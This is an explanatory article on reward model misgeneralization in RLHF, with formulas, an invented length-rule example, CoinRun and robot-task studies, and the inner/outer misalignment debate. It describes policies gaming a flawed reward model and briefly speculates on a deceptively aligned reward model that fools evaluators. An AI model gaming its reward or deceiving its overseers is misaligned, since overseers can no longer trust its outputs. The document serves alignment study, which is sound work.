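# Reward model misgeneralization as a flawed objective for the policy

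## How a reward model stands between human evaluators and a language model

Reward model misgeneralization is a fault in the training of AI systems, especially language models. Developers often improve a language model by having people compare pairs of its answers. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the people judged every pair correctly, but the reward model learned the wrong rule from their choices, such as that longer answers are better. Its scores will be right on pairs like those the people saw and wrong on many others. This is a failure of generalization in the reward model, since its data were sound, but it gives the language model a flawed objective, since the language model is trained to raise those scores. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make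 AI systems do what their designers intend, use *inner* misalignment for a system that learns something other than its training objective and *outer* misalignment for an objective that is itself wrong. The same mistake can therefore be called inner misalignment in the reward model and outer misalignment in the language model.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes well-rewarded acts more likely. The system being trained is called the *policy*. Here the policy is a language model, and its acts are answers to prompts. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularizing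 the method in its present form. They divide it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy against that reward model. Developers usually start with a model already trained to imitate sample answers written by people.

To collect feedback, developers show an evaluator two answers to the same prompt, and the evaluator marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. A reward model fitted to such comparisons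 receives only the prompt, the winner and the loser, not the reason for the choice.

Comparisons are popular because the alternatives are harder. Liu and colleagues observe that people can often choose between two answers when they would struggle to write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness also have no single correct answer for a model to imitate. People don't have to write down a formula for a good answer either, which Casper and colleagues count among the method's advantages.

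The reward model typically begins as a pretrained language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the whole network until its numbers agree with the evaluators' choices. In the last step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score high. This process repeats with the updated policy.

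Reinforcement learning produces too many responses for human evaluators to score them all themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes two models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that each training step in the main reinforcement learning stage used a batch of 8,192 responses, sixteen to a prompt. A single response could run to 80,000 tokens (word fragments), later to 128,000. For the Super model, NVIDIA carried forward the version it had after 120 steps, or about 980,000 responses. Automatic checkers scored some of these and a reward model scored others. A person who spent one minute on each response would need about eight working years to score them all, and could not work ahead, because every update changes the policy and therefore the responses that need scoring. A reward model can score responses much faster, but it extrapolates from the finite sample of judgements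 that evaluators had time to make, so the policy is never trained on the evaluators' judgement directly.

### What each step optimizes

Write $\hat r(a)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $a$: the *learned reward*. The *true reward*, $r^*(a)$, is the score the answer deserves by the designers' intention, and nobody observes it. To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that an evaluator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

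$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the *log loss*, the average over all comparisons in the dataset of

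$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{winner}) - \hat r(\text{loser})\big).$$

A reward model's loss on a comparison is 0.13 if it scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores that response two points below, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer leaves the loss unchanged, which is why, as Liu and colleagues point out, a learned reward has meaning only as a comparison between answers. The loss also contains no term for any answer outside the dataset. The Bradley-Terry model simplifies by assuming that all evaluators share one scale of quality, although they differ in expertise and values.

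The policy's objective has two parts. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reward training. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

that is, the expected learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The distance in the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take an answer that the policy produces, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's answers. If the two policies are identical, the result is zero. If the policy has made each of its answers ten times as probable as before, the result is about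 2.3.

The number $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for that distance. With $\beta = 0.1$, a KL divergence of 2.3 subtracts 0.23 points, so moving the policy that far improves the objective only if it raises the expected learned reward by more than 0.23. Developers impose the penalty because they know the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough can exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes this effect, which researchers call *overoptimization*, as one in which the scores may keep rising while quality by a separate measure falls.

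This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting this expression into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}})$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi_{\text{opt}}$.

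The optimal policy reweights each of the reference policy's answers by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy produces two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that the reference policy would never give stays at probability zero whatever its score. Actual training only approximates this optimum. Proximal Policy Optimization, the classic algorithm for this, moves towards it in small steps by limiting how far each update can go.

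Neither the objective nor its solution includes the true reward $r^*$. The optimal policy is the best one for the learned reward $\hat r$, so it serves the designers only to the extent that $\hat r$ tracks $r^*$ on the answers the policy learns to produce.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

A large share of reinforcement learning for language models now uses no learned reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these two fields as the usual domains for "verifiable" rewards. For open-ended tasks, according to the same paper, recent work often has a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria.

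Developers still use learned rewards where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes the classic approach to open-ended quality and scores the policy's answers with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Other developers have changed the form of the reward model. A *generative* reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after written reasoning, whereas the older scalar kind outputs only a number. NVIDIA trained a generative one on human preference data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing evidence that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced scalar reward models with the policy network itself, which served as the generative reward model and used only a small set of human annotations.

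*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that policies tend to exploit weaknesses in the reward model more as they become larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model is smaller than the policy. Generative reward models helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA trained a larger reward model on more data.

The companies behind the best-known closed models publish less about their methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training material, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Neither description establishes whether a separate reward model was used. OpenAI gave more detail about one reward after investigating, in 2026, why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. It traced this unintended habit to a reward meant to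 encourage a "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, that reward tended to favour outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* calls the reward a "reward signal", which could mean either a learned or a hand-written reward.

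### Inner and outer misalignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for such failures. It defines an *optimizer* strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Since the definition depends on internal structure, behaviour alone cannot establish that something is an optimizer.

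Most trained networks need not be optimizers in this sense, but some could be. The training algorithm selects among networks using a criterion called the *base objective*, which programmers write or choose. If the selected network runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word they gloss as "below") and call the criterion that guides its search the *mesa-objective*. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to produce that did well on the training data.

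*Outer misalignment* is a gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and *inner misalignment* is a gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. In the 2019 paper, the base objective can already be a learned reward model, though the paper is mainly about inner misalignment.

Many later writers use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any case in which a system receives correct training signals and still learns to pursue the wrong thing, whether or not it runs an internal search. The corresponding technical term is *goal misgeneralization*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it without the structural assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues, so the model need not contain any representation of a goal. On their account, a model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour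 fits some other goal. When they turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they class as a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

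"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned identical rewards throughout training, and running right appears to have been the easier rule to learn. Agents became far better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, which supports this explanation. The original agent did not ignore the coin entirely, though. It missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated the coin as invisible would have.

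CoinRun is a case of *policy misgeneralization* because the reward was correct throughout and the policy generalized wrongly from it. On the loose definition, it is also a clear case of inner misalignment. The strict definition would require evidence that the network searches over possible actions with "go right" as its internal criterion. But Langosco and colleagues define their phenomenon by behaviour, which a set of learned reflexes could also produce.

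## Why one error counts as inner for the reward model and outer for the policy

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong rule from a correct reward. When a reward model misgeneralizes, the wrong rule appears one stage earlier, in the network that supplies the reward, so the policy can follow its training signal faithfully and still go wrong. A small numerical example, invented for this report, shows both the reward model learning the wrong rule and the policy following it.

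### A reward model that learned length

Suppose evaluators compare answers to factual questions. In every pair, one answer is correct and has 200 words, while the other is wrong and has 100. The evaluators always pick the correct one. Let the true reward $r^*$ be 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward model, however, has learned to score answers by length, and its reward $\hat r$ is 2 points per 100 words.

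The two scoring rules define a good answer differently, but they agree on every pair in the data. The true reward gives the winner 2 and the loser 0, and the learned reward gives them 4 and 2. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the two scores, which is 2 under both rules. Both rules therefore assign the evaluator's choice a probability of 0.88, which gives a log loss of 0.127.

Further fitting would not separate the two sets of scores. Because these evaluators never make a mistake, a wider gap always lowers the loss, but doubling either set widens the gap to 4 and lowers the loss to the same 0.018. New test pairs of the same kind would not help either, since the length rule ranks all of them correctly.

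Now suppose the policy faces a question that it can answer in three ways:

| Answer | Content | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, 100 words | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Correct, 200 words | 0.39 | 2 | 4 |
| C | Wrong, 500 words | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |

A resembles the losers in the training pairs, and B resembles the winners. No evaluator has compared anything like C, but the length rule still gives it the highest score of the three.

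The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 4$, the multipliers for A, B and C are 1.65, 2.72 and 12.2. With $\beta = 1$, a weaker penalty, they are 7.39, 54.6 and about 22,000. This gives the following policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | Mean reward error |
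|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 2.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 45.6% | 48.8% | 5.6% | 3.43 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 9.34 | 0.17 | 7.16 |

With $\beta = 4$, the policy gets better, because most of the probability that A loses goes to B. With $\beta = 1$, C gets nearly all the probability, and the mean true reward drops to less than a quarter of its starting value. The mean learned reward rises in both cases, so a developer who watched only that number would think the second policy was much better.

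The last column needs adjusting because a learned reward is only defined up to a constant, and here it is 2 points above the true reward on both kinds of answer in the training data. With that offset subtracted, the learned scores for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 8, while the true rewards are 0, 2 and 0. The reward model is therefore exactly right about A and B but scores C 8 points too high. Its average error is 0.08 over the reference policy's answers and about 7.2 over those of the policy trained with $\beta = 1$. The error differs because the mix of answers changes between rows of the table, while the reward model stays the same.

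The low penalty is not the problem, because optimization of the same strength works well when the scores are right. With $\beta = 1$ and the true reward swapped in, the optimal policy gives the correct answer 83% of the time, for a mean true reward of 1.65.

The policy also succeeded at the task it was trained on, which was to maximize the mean learned reward minus the KL penalty. It scored 5.51 (9.34 minus 3.83), whereas a policy that always gave the correct answer, B, would have scored only 3.06 (4 minus 0.94).

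### One fault, two labels

Each of the two networks had its own training run, with its own objective. Comparing what each one learned with the objective it had gives these labels:

| System | Objective in training | What it learned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Predict the evaluators' choices, all of them correct | To score by length | Inner misalignment, in the loose sense |
| Policy | Raise the learned reward, which tracks length | To write long answers | Outer misalignment |

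The top row holds only because no evaluator erred. If the evaluators had favoured long wrong answers, a reward model that reproduced that preference would have learned its objective perfectly.

The two faults in the table are the same error. If we lower the learned reward of C from 10 to 2 and train the policy again from the reference model, the policy gives the correct answer 83% of the time, exactly as it would under the true reward. This corrects the policy's "outer" problem without a separate fix. Patching only the policy leaves a reward model that will cause the same error in the next policy trained on it.

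### The reward model in the alignment literature

The idea that a reward model and a policy can be aligned or misaligned separately predates the terms inner and outer. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting an agent's training into two parts. A reward model learns what to achieve from user feedback, and the agent learns how to achieve it. One advantage they list is that developers can then distinguish the policy's alignment from the reward model's.

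Leike and colleagues hoped reward modeling would deal with all "design specification problems", meaning cases where an agent's incentives differ from the objectives its user intends. Writing down a reward function that avoids every such problem looks hopeless, but they argue that the problems should disappear if developers can provide the right data and the reward model generalizes correctly. The second condition fails in the length example. Reward modeling turns a specification problem for the agent into a generalization problem for the reward model, so when the reward model generalizes incorrectly, the agent has a specification problem again.

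Their supporting argument is a short existence proof. If the set of all courses of action that avoid the listed problems is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay inside it. One such function rewards the agent only while its whole history belongs to the set. They acknowledge that this establishes little, because the network must also be able to represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalize correctly, and the agent must then learn to behave accordingly. In the length example, the right reward function exists and is extremely simple, but the comparisons did not favour it over length.

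Leike and colleagues describe what an agent does with a flawed reward model in terms of specification. In *reward gaming*, the agent gets more reward than intended by exploiting "some misspecification in the reward function". In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward. The shift towards C is reward gaming, since the policy produces what the reward model overrates but leaves the reward model unchanged. They write that better reward models can solve reward gaming in principle, but that whether this works in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions.

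A failure that starts in the policy is called the *reward-result gap*. It is the difference between the reward model that trained the policy and the reward function that the finished policy seems to be optimizing, as a perfect version of *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The gap can open even if the reward model is correct, for example because the agent explored too little or because rewards came too rarely to learn from.

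For the policies in the example, the recovery is exact. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the first term is −3.51 for A, −1.51 for B and 4.49 for C. The second term is 5.51 for all three answers, and adding it gives 2, 4 and 10. The policy's behaviour encodes only the length rule. The reward-result gap is therefore zero, and the failure arises entirely before policy training.

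Hubinger and colleagues translated this scheme into their own terms a year later. They equate Leike and colleagues' reward model with the base objective and the recovered reward function with the *behavioural objective*, the goal a system appears to pursue. A misaligned mesa-optimizer is then one possible cause of a reward-result gap. If the learned reward is the base objective, as in this translation, a reward model that rewards length is a case of outer misalignment for the policy.

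They also define the reward-result gap more loosely, as the difference between what a learned algorithm visibly does and what the programmers want. This agrees with the original definition only if the reward model matches what the programmers want. In the length example, the policy matches the reward model perfectly, but its behavior is far from what the programmers want. By the looser definition, this is a large gap, even though nothing went wrong in the policy's training.

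A learned reward resembles both a base objective and a mesa-objective. Developers choose it as the criterion for training policies, as they would any base objective. But nobody wrote the reward itself. Like a mesa-objective, it is a rule that an optimization process found to be good enough for the training data. An error in it is therefore inner for the reward model, whose training produced the wrong rule, and outer for the policy, which is trained on that rule.

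Hubinger's later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), discusses the reward model under both outer and inner alignment. For each proposal, Hubinger asks whether people would like a model that really was trying to optimize the reward it trained on (outer alignment) and whether training will produce such a model (inner alignment). In one proposal, "narrow reward modeling", developers train a reward model and an agent together for a single domain, and train the agent to halt if a situation is too unlike those it knows. They also use transparency tools to examine the internal workings of both networks.

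Hubinger's outer alignment question is whether the learned reward model is correct, in the limit, over the domain where the agent believes that it is on distribution. The inner alignment question is whether there is deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour "in either the reward model or the agent". The reward model's accuracy is therefore an outer issue, and its internal workings are an inner one. This inner category is narrower than the one in the table above. A crude length rule involves no deception, so it would probably fall under outer alignment alone in Hubinger's scheme. Calling it an inner failure of the reward model extends the scheme to ordinary bad generalization.

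Both qualifications in his outer question affect the verdict on the length example, starting with the restriction to a domain. If the agent recognizes a 500-word answer as unfamiliar and halts, only A and B remain, and on those the learned reward differs from the true reward by a constant. With $\beta = 1$, the policy then gives the correct answer 83% of the time. The reward model therefore passes the outer test on a domain of A and B but fails it when the domain also includes the 500-word answer.

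The other qualification is "in the limit". The length rule gives B a 0.25% chance of beating C, so a comparison in which an evaluator preferred B would give the reward model a loss of 6.0, compared with its usual 0.127. If developers keep collecting comparisons while the policy changes, such pairs will appear, and training on them will force the reward model to drop the rule. The proposal as a whole could then count as outer aligned, because the error disappears in the limit, even though the policy trained on today's reward model gives C nine times in ten. Hubinger calls outer alignment here very hard to determine either way, because it depends on the limiting behaviour of a complex process.

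### Whether a reward model can be an optimizer

Under the strict definition, only a system that runs an internal search can be inner misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally do not qualify. A scalar reward model resembles a classifier here, since scoring an answer does not require searching through alternatives. A reward model that runs no search has no mesa-objective that could be misaligned with its base objective, however badly it generalizes. The table therefore uses "inner" in the loose sense, and "generalization failure" would be the right term under the strict definition.

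The loose label is still partly justified, because a reward model supplies one of the two things the strict definition requires, a scoring function. The other is a search, which the training algorithm supplies during reinforcement learning. Developers can also add a search without training the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the reference policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With four draws in the length example, the result is the correct answer B 83% of the time. With a hundred draws, answer C appears at least once in 63% of cases and is picked whenever it appears, so the share of correct answers falls to 37%.

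The sampler and reward model together fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because they search through possible outputs for one that scores well on a function represented inside the system. They aren't a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues reserve for optimizers that training itself finds. In a footnote, they distinguish agents that are optimizers by design from possible agents that also learn the optimization steps. Best-of-n sampling is the first kind, since programmers wrote the search. But its objective was learned, and it is wrong even though the training comparisons were all correct. If the search had been learned too, this would be inner misalignment in the strict sense.

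If the reward model did run a search of its own, the label would be literally correct, and the errors might also be of a different kind. The length rule overrates C whether or not anyone is checking, and a single well-chosen comparison exposes it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer models its base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a reward model could match evaluators' judgments on every comparison they thought to make, then score the policy's answers in whatever way moved the policy towards the reward model's own objective. More comparisons would not reliably reveal this, so developers would have to look inside the network.

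That is speculative, but Hubinger thinks outer alignment depends partly on whether the reward model "will itself develop optimization in the limit", and one safeguard he suggests is to verify that it performs no optimization at all. A reward model that scored even very strange outputs correctly might need to work out their consequences, which could require some internal planning. If so, the safeguard would tend to rule out the reward models least likely to make the length mistake, because they would be the most likely to count as optimizers.

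Generative reward models are also less like image classifiers than scalar reward models are. Their written reasoning can include weighing alternatives, but that alone does not show that the network searches for outputs that serve an objective of its own.

### Where the system ends

Hubinger and colleagues named inner and outer alignment problems for where they occur. An inner problem lies entirely within the machine learning system, and an outer one lies between the system and the humans outside it. Whether a reward model's error is inner or outer therefore depends on what counts as the system.

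One version of this problem is called *reward model hacking*. Suppose a perfect reward signal exists but is impractical to use at every training step, perhaps because it requires careful human judgement. Developers use it to train a reward model, which is wrong about some off-distribution outputs, and the policy exploits those errors. Suppose also that the policy has no hidden goal and really does optimize the learned reward. The result looks like misalignment with a perfect reward signal and no misaligned inner optimizer, so it seems to be neither outer nor inner misalignment.

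The puzzle goes away once the reward model's training counts as a training run in its own right. The reward model had a perfect signal and learned something else from it, which is an inner failure in the loose sense. Another way to reach the same verdict is to treat both networks as one AI system that takes in comparisons and produces answers. The reward model is then an internal component, no more "the objective" than any layer of the policy is. The objective of the combined system is the evaluators' judgement, which was correct, but the system learned to write long answers. On this view the whole failure is inner, and the outer half of the table no longer applies.

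The single-system view seems most natural when the two networks learn at the same time and the user gives feedback throughout, as Leike and colleagues intended. The learned reward then changes along with the policy, so no single version of it is the objective for the whole run. If developers instead fit a reward model once, freeze it and train a policy against it, the frozen network is in practice the policy's objective, and the two-level description fits better.

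The boundary can also move outward to include the developers' choice of comparisons. They collected only pairs in which the longer answer was also the correct one. Such a dataset arguably doesn't specify what they wanted, since it is equally compatible with wanting length. The fault would then lie in the specification, and even the reward model's failure would be outer. Under this reading, the reward model's objective was low loss on the collected pairs, which the length rule fully met. The table is based on a different objective, agreement with the evaluators on any pair of answers, because developers build a reward model to score answers that no evaluator has seen. The length rule fails at that objective when comparing B with C.

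Calling the error inner or outer doesn't change what happened or what would have prevented it. The evaluators chose correctly, the learned rewards were 2, 4 and 10, and the policy trained with $\beta = 1$ gives C about 90% of the time. Comparisons that included long wrong answers would have prevented the error.

*Reframing inner alignment*, by davidad (David Dalrymple, 2022), redraws the distinction in a way that leads to the same dependence. It divides the work into two steps. *Reward Specification* means finding a function $J$ that scores whole policies, such that policies with nearly the best possible score are desirable. $J$ takes account of everything a policy would do, including in situations it never met in training. *Adequate Policy Learning* means finding a policy whose score is nearly the best possible. Erik Jenner objected in the comments that this gives a familiar label a new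 meaning, because specification would have to cover the problems that people usually group under inner alignment.

Alex Turner raised a different objection there, that some policies would surely exploit adversarial inputs to $J$ and do harm that $J$ did not reflect. davidad agreed that this holds for most choices of $J$, but replied that any adversarial example for $J$ would be an outer alignment problem. Answer C is such an example for the length rule. If the learned reward is $J$, its error is outer, which matches the policy's row of the table.

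In the same discussion, however, davidad says that the first step only has to define $J$ as a mathematical function. Computing guaranteed bounds on its value, which is likely to be extremely hard, belongs to the second step. This distinction can change how a reward model's error is classified. Suppose $J$ is defined as the score that careful evaluators would give a policy if they could judge every answer it might produce. Computing that score is impractical, and a reward model is a practical way to estimate it. In the length example, $J$ is then correct, and the reward model's mistake falls under Adequate Policy Learning, the step that replaces inner alignment. This stretches the remark somewhat, since davidad was discussing formal verification, not learned estimates. Still, whether the same network counts as part of the specification or part of the search for a policy depends on whether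 developers treat its scores as the goal or as an estimate of it.

Difficulties like this may be why some researchers doubt that alignment work divides into outer and inner problems at all. davidad quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, as saying that he does not expect alignment problems to split into an outer set and an inner set, each with its own solution that developers then combine.

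One can describe the failure without calling it inner or outer. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* treats reward misgeneralization as its own category, named for where the error arises. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, sorts systems by their roles. The *main* system acts in the world, and *helper* systems train or check it. A reward model is a helper, and a scheme fails if the main system exploits its helpers.

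Unlike the terms inner and outer, this vocabulary draws attention to whether training gives the main system any reason to find the helper's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the main system's ability to exploit a helper as medium both for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and for imitation learning, in which a model copies examples. It rates the incentive and the overall risk as high for reinforcement learning, but the incentive as low and the risk as low to medium for imitation learning. The length example illustrates the low incentive under imitation learning, since a policy that merely imitated the reference model would give answer C once in a hundred times, however many points the reward model awarded that answer.

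## How a reward model can fit its comparisons and be wrong elsewhere

The reward model that learned length went wrong even though its evaluators made no mistakes. Casper and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from bad feedback, writing that reward models can misgeneralize "even from correctly-labeled training data". They class it as a fundamental problem, meaning that fully overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Silviu Pitis's *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* lists reward misgeneralization, model misspecification and ambiguous preferences as separate categories. Casper and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean that the reward model has the wrong form from the start, for instance because a single function has to represent people who disagree. Misgeneralization can happen even if the form is right and the network could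 in principle represent the true reward.

A reward model can fit its comparisons and be wrong elsewhere because correct comparisons leave many scores undetermined. Those scores then depend on patterns that happen to hold in the training data and on what the network learned in pretraining.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much of a reward function each kind of data could reveal if there were an infinite amount of it. If several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, the true one is only *partially identifiable*. This can be harmless. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever developers want to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if, for all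 reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt passes this test, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. It drops out of the difference between any two answers' scores, so the data stay the same, and the normalizer $Z(x)$ cancels it in the optimal policy.

Adding a constant to the scores of only some answers to a prompt can change the optimal policy without changing how well the reward model fits the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if evaluators have compared two answers many times, the frequency of their choices fixes the gap between the two scores. These gaps add up, so if B is one point above A and C is two points above B, then C is three points above A, even if nobody compared A with C. If evaluators compared D and E only with each other, however, the data fix the gap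 between D and E but not their scores relative to A, B and C. Raising both by 50 points would leave the log loss unchanged, and the optimal policy would then answer D or E almost every time, unless the reference policy practically never did. An answer that no evaluator has seen can have any score without affecting the loss.

Preference datasets usually contain one or a few comparisons per prompt, though each prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers. Almost every score a reward model gives in use is therefore extrapolated from other prompts.

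Skalse and colleagues prove their results for environments in which an agent takes many steps, producing a sequence of states and actions called a *trajectory*. Suppose evaluators choose between trajectories with exactly the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If they compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, the data leave the reward ambiguous in two ways. First, it can vary by *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. This never changes the best policy. Second, steps the agent can't reach from its starting states may have any reward. The second ambiguity is harmless until someone uses the learned reward in an environment where the agent can reach those steps. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments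 have very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well.

Evaluators who always pick the better answer reveal less than noisy ones, because their choices give the order of the answers but not the size of the reward gaps between them. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$ and two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, a gap of one point makes the optimal policy give the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of five points 99%. Noiseless comparisons can't distinguish these cases. Skalse and colleagues find that even without a KL penalty, order alone can be insufficient if outcomes are random, because the best policy may depend on whether a small chance of an excellent outcome is better than a near-certain good one.

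These theorems describe the best case, with unlimited data and evaluators who behave exactly as the model assumes. Real datasets are finite, so they leave at least as much about the reward function undetermined.

### Features that go together in the data

A reward model extrapolates from its training answers to new ones through the features they share. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues use to explain the method, the score is a weighted sum of features. The log loss then depends only on how the features differ between the winning and losing answers, so the data can determine only the combinations of weights that affect the difference in their scores.

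Suppose every winning answer contains one more correct fact and one more citation than the losing answer. If a correct fact has weight $w_1$ and a citation has weight $w_2$, the score gap is always $w_1 + w_2$. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all produce a gap of 2 and therefore the same loss on every comparison. But an answer with no correct facts and five invented citations scores 0 with the first weights, 5 with the second and 10 with the third.

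Relying on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters is called *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label pairs of trajectories. They trained a small network on 52,326 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from unseen trajectories. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

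| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies in the third column failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because reinforcement learning went badly. Tien and colleagues checked this in all three tasks, and each time the learned reward scored the failing policy above the policy trained on the true reward. In feeding, for example, the scores were 277 and 124. Policy training had therefore succeeded by the learned reward's standard.

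In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, so in front, a smaller signed difference also means a shorter distance. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference. As a result, it correctly scored feeding above spilling, but gave still higher scores to a spoon behind the patient's head.

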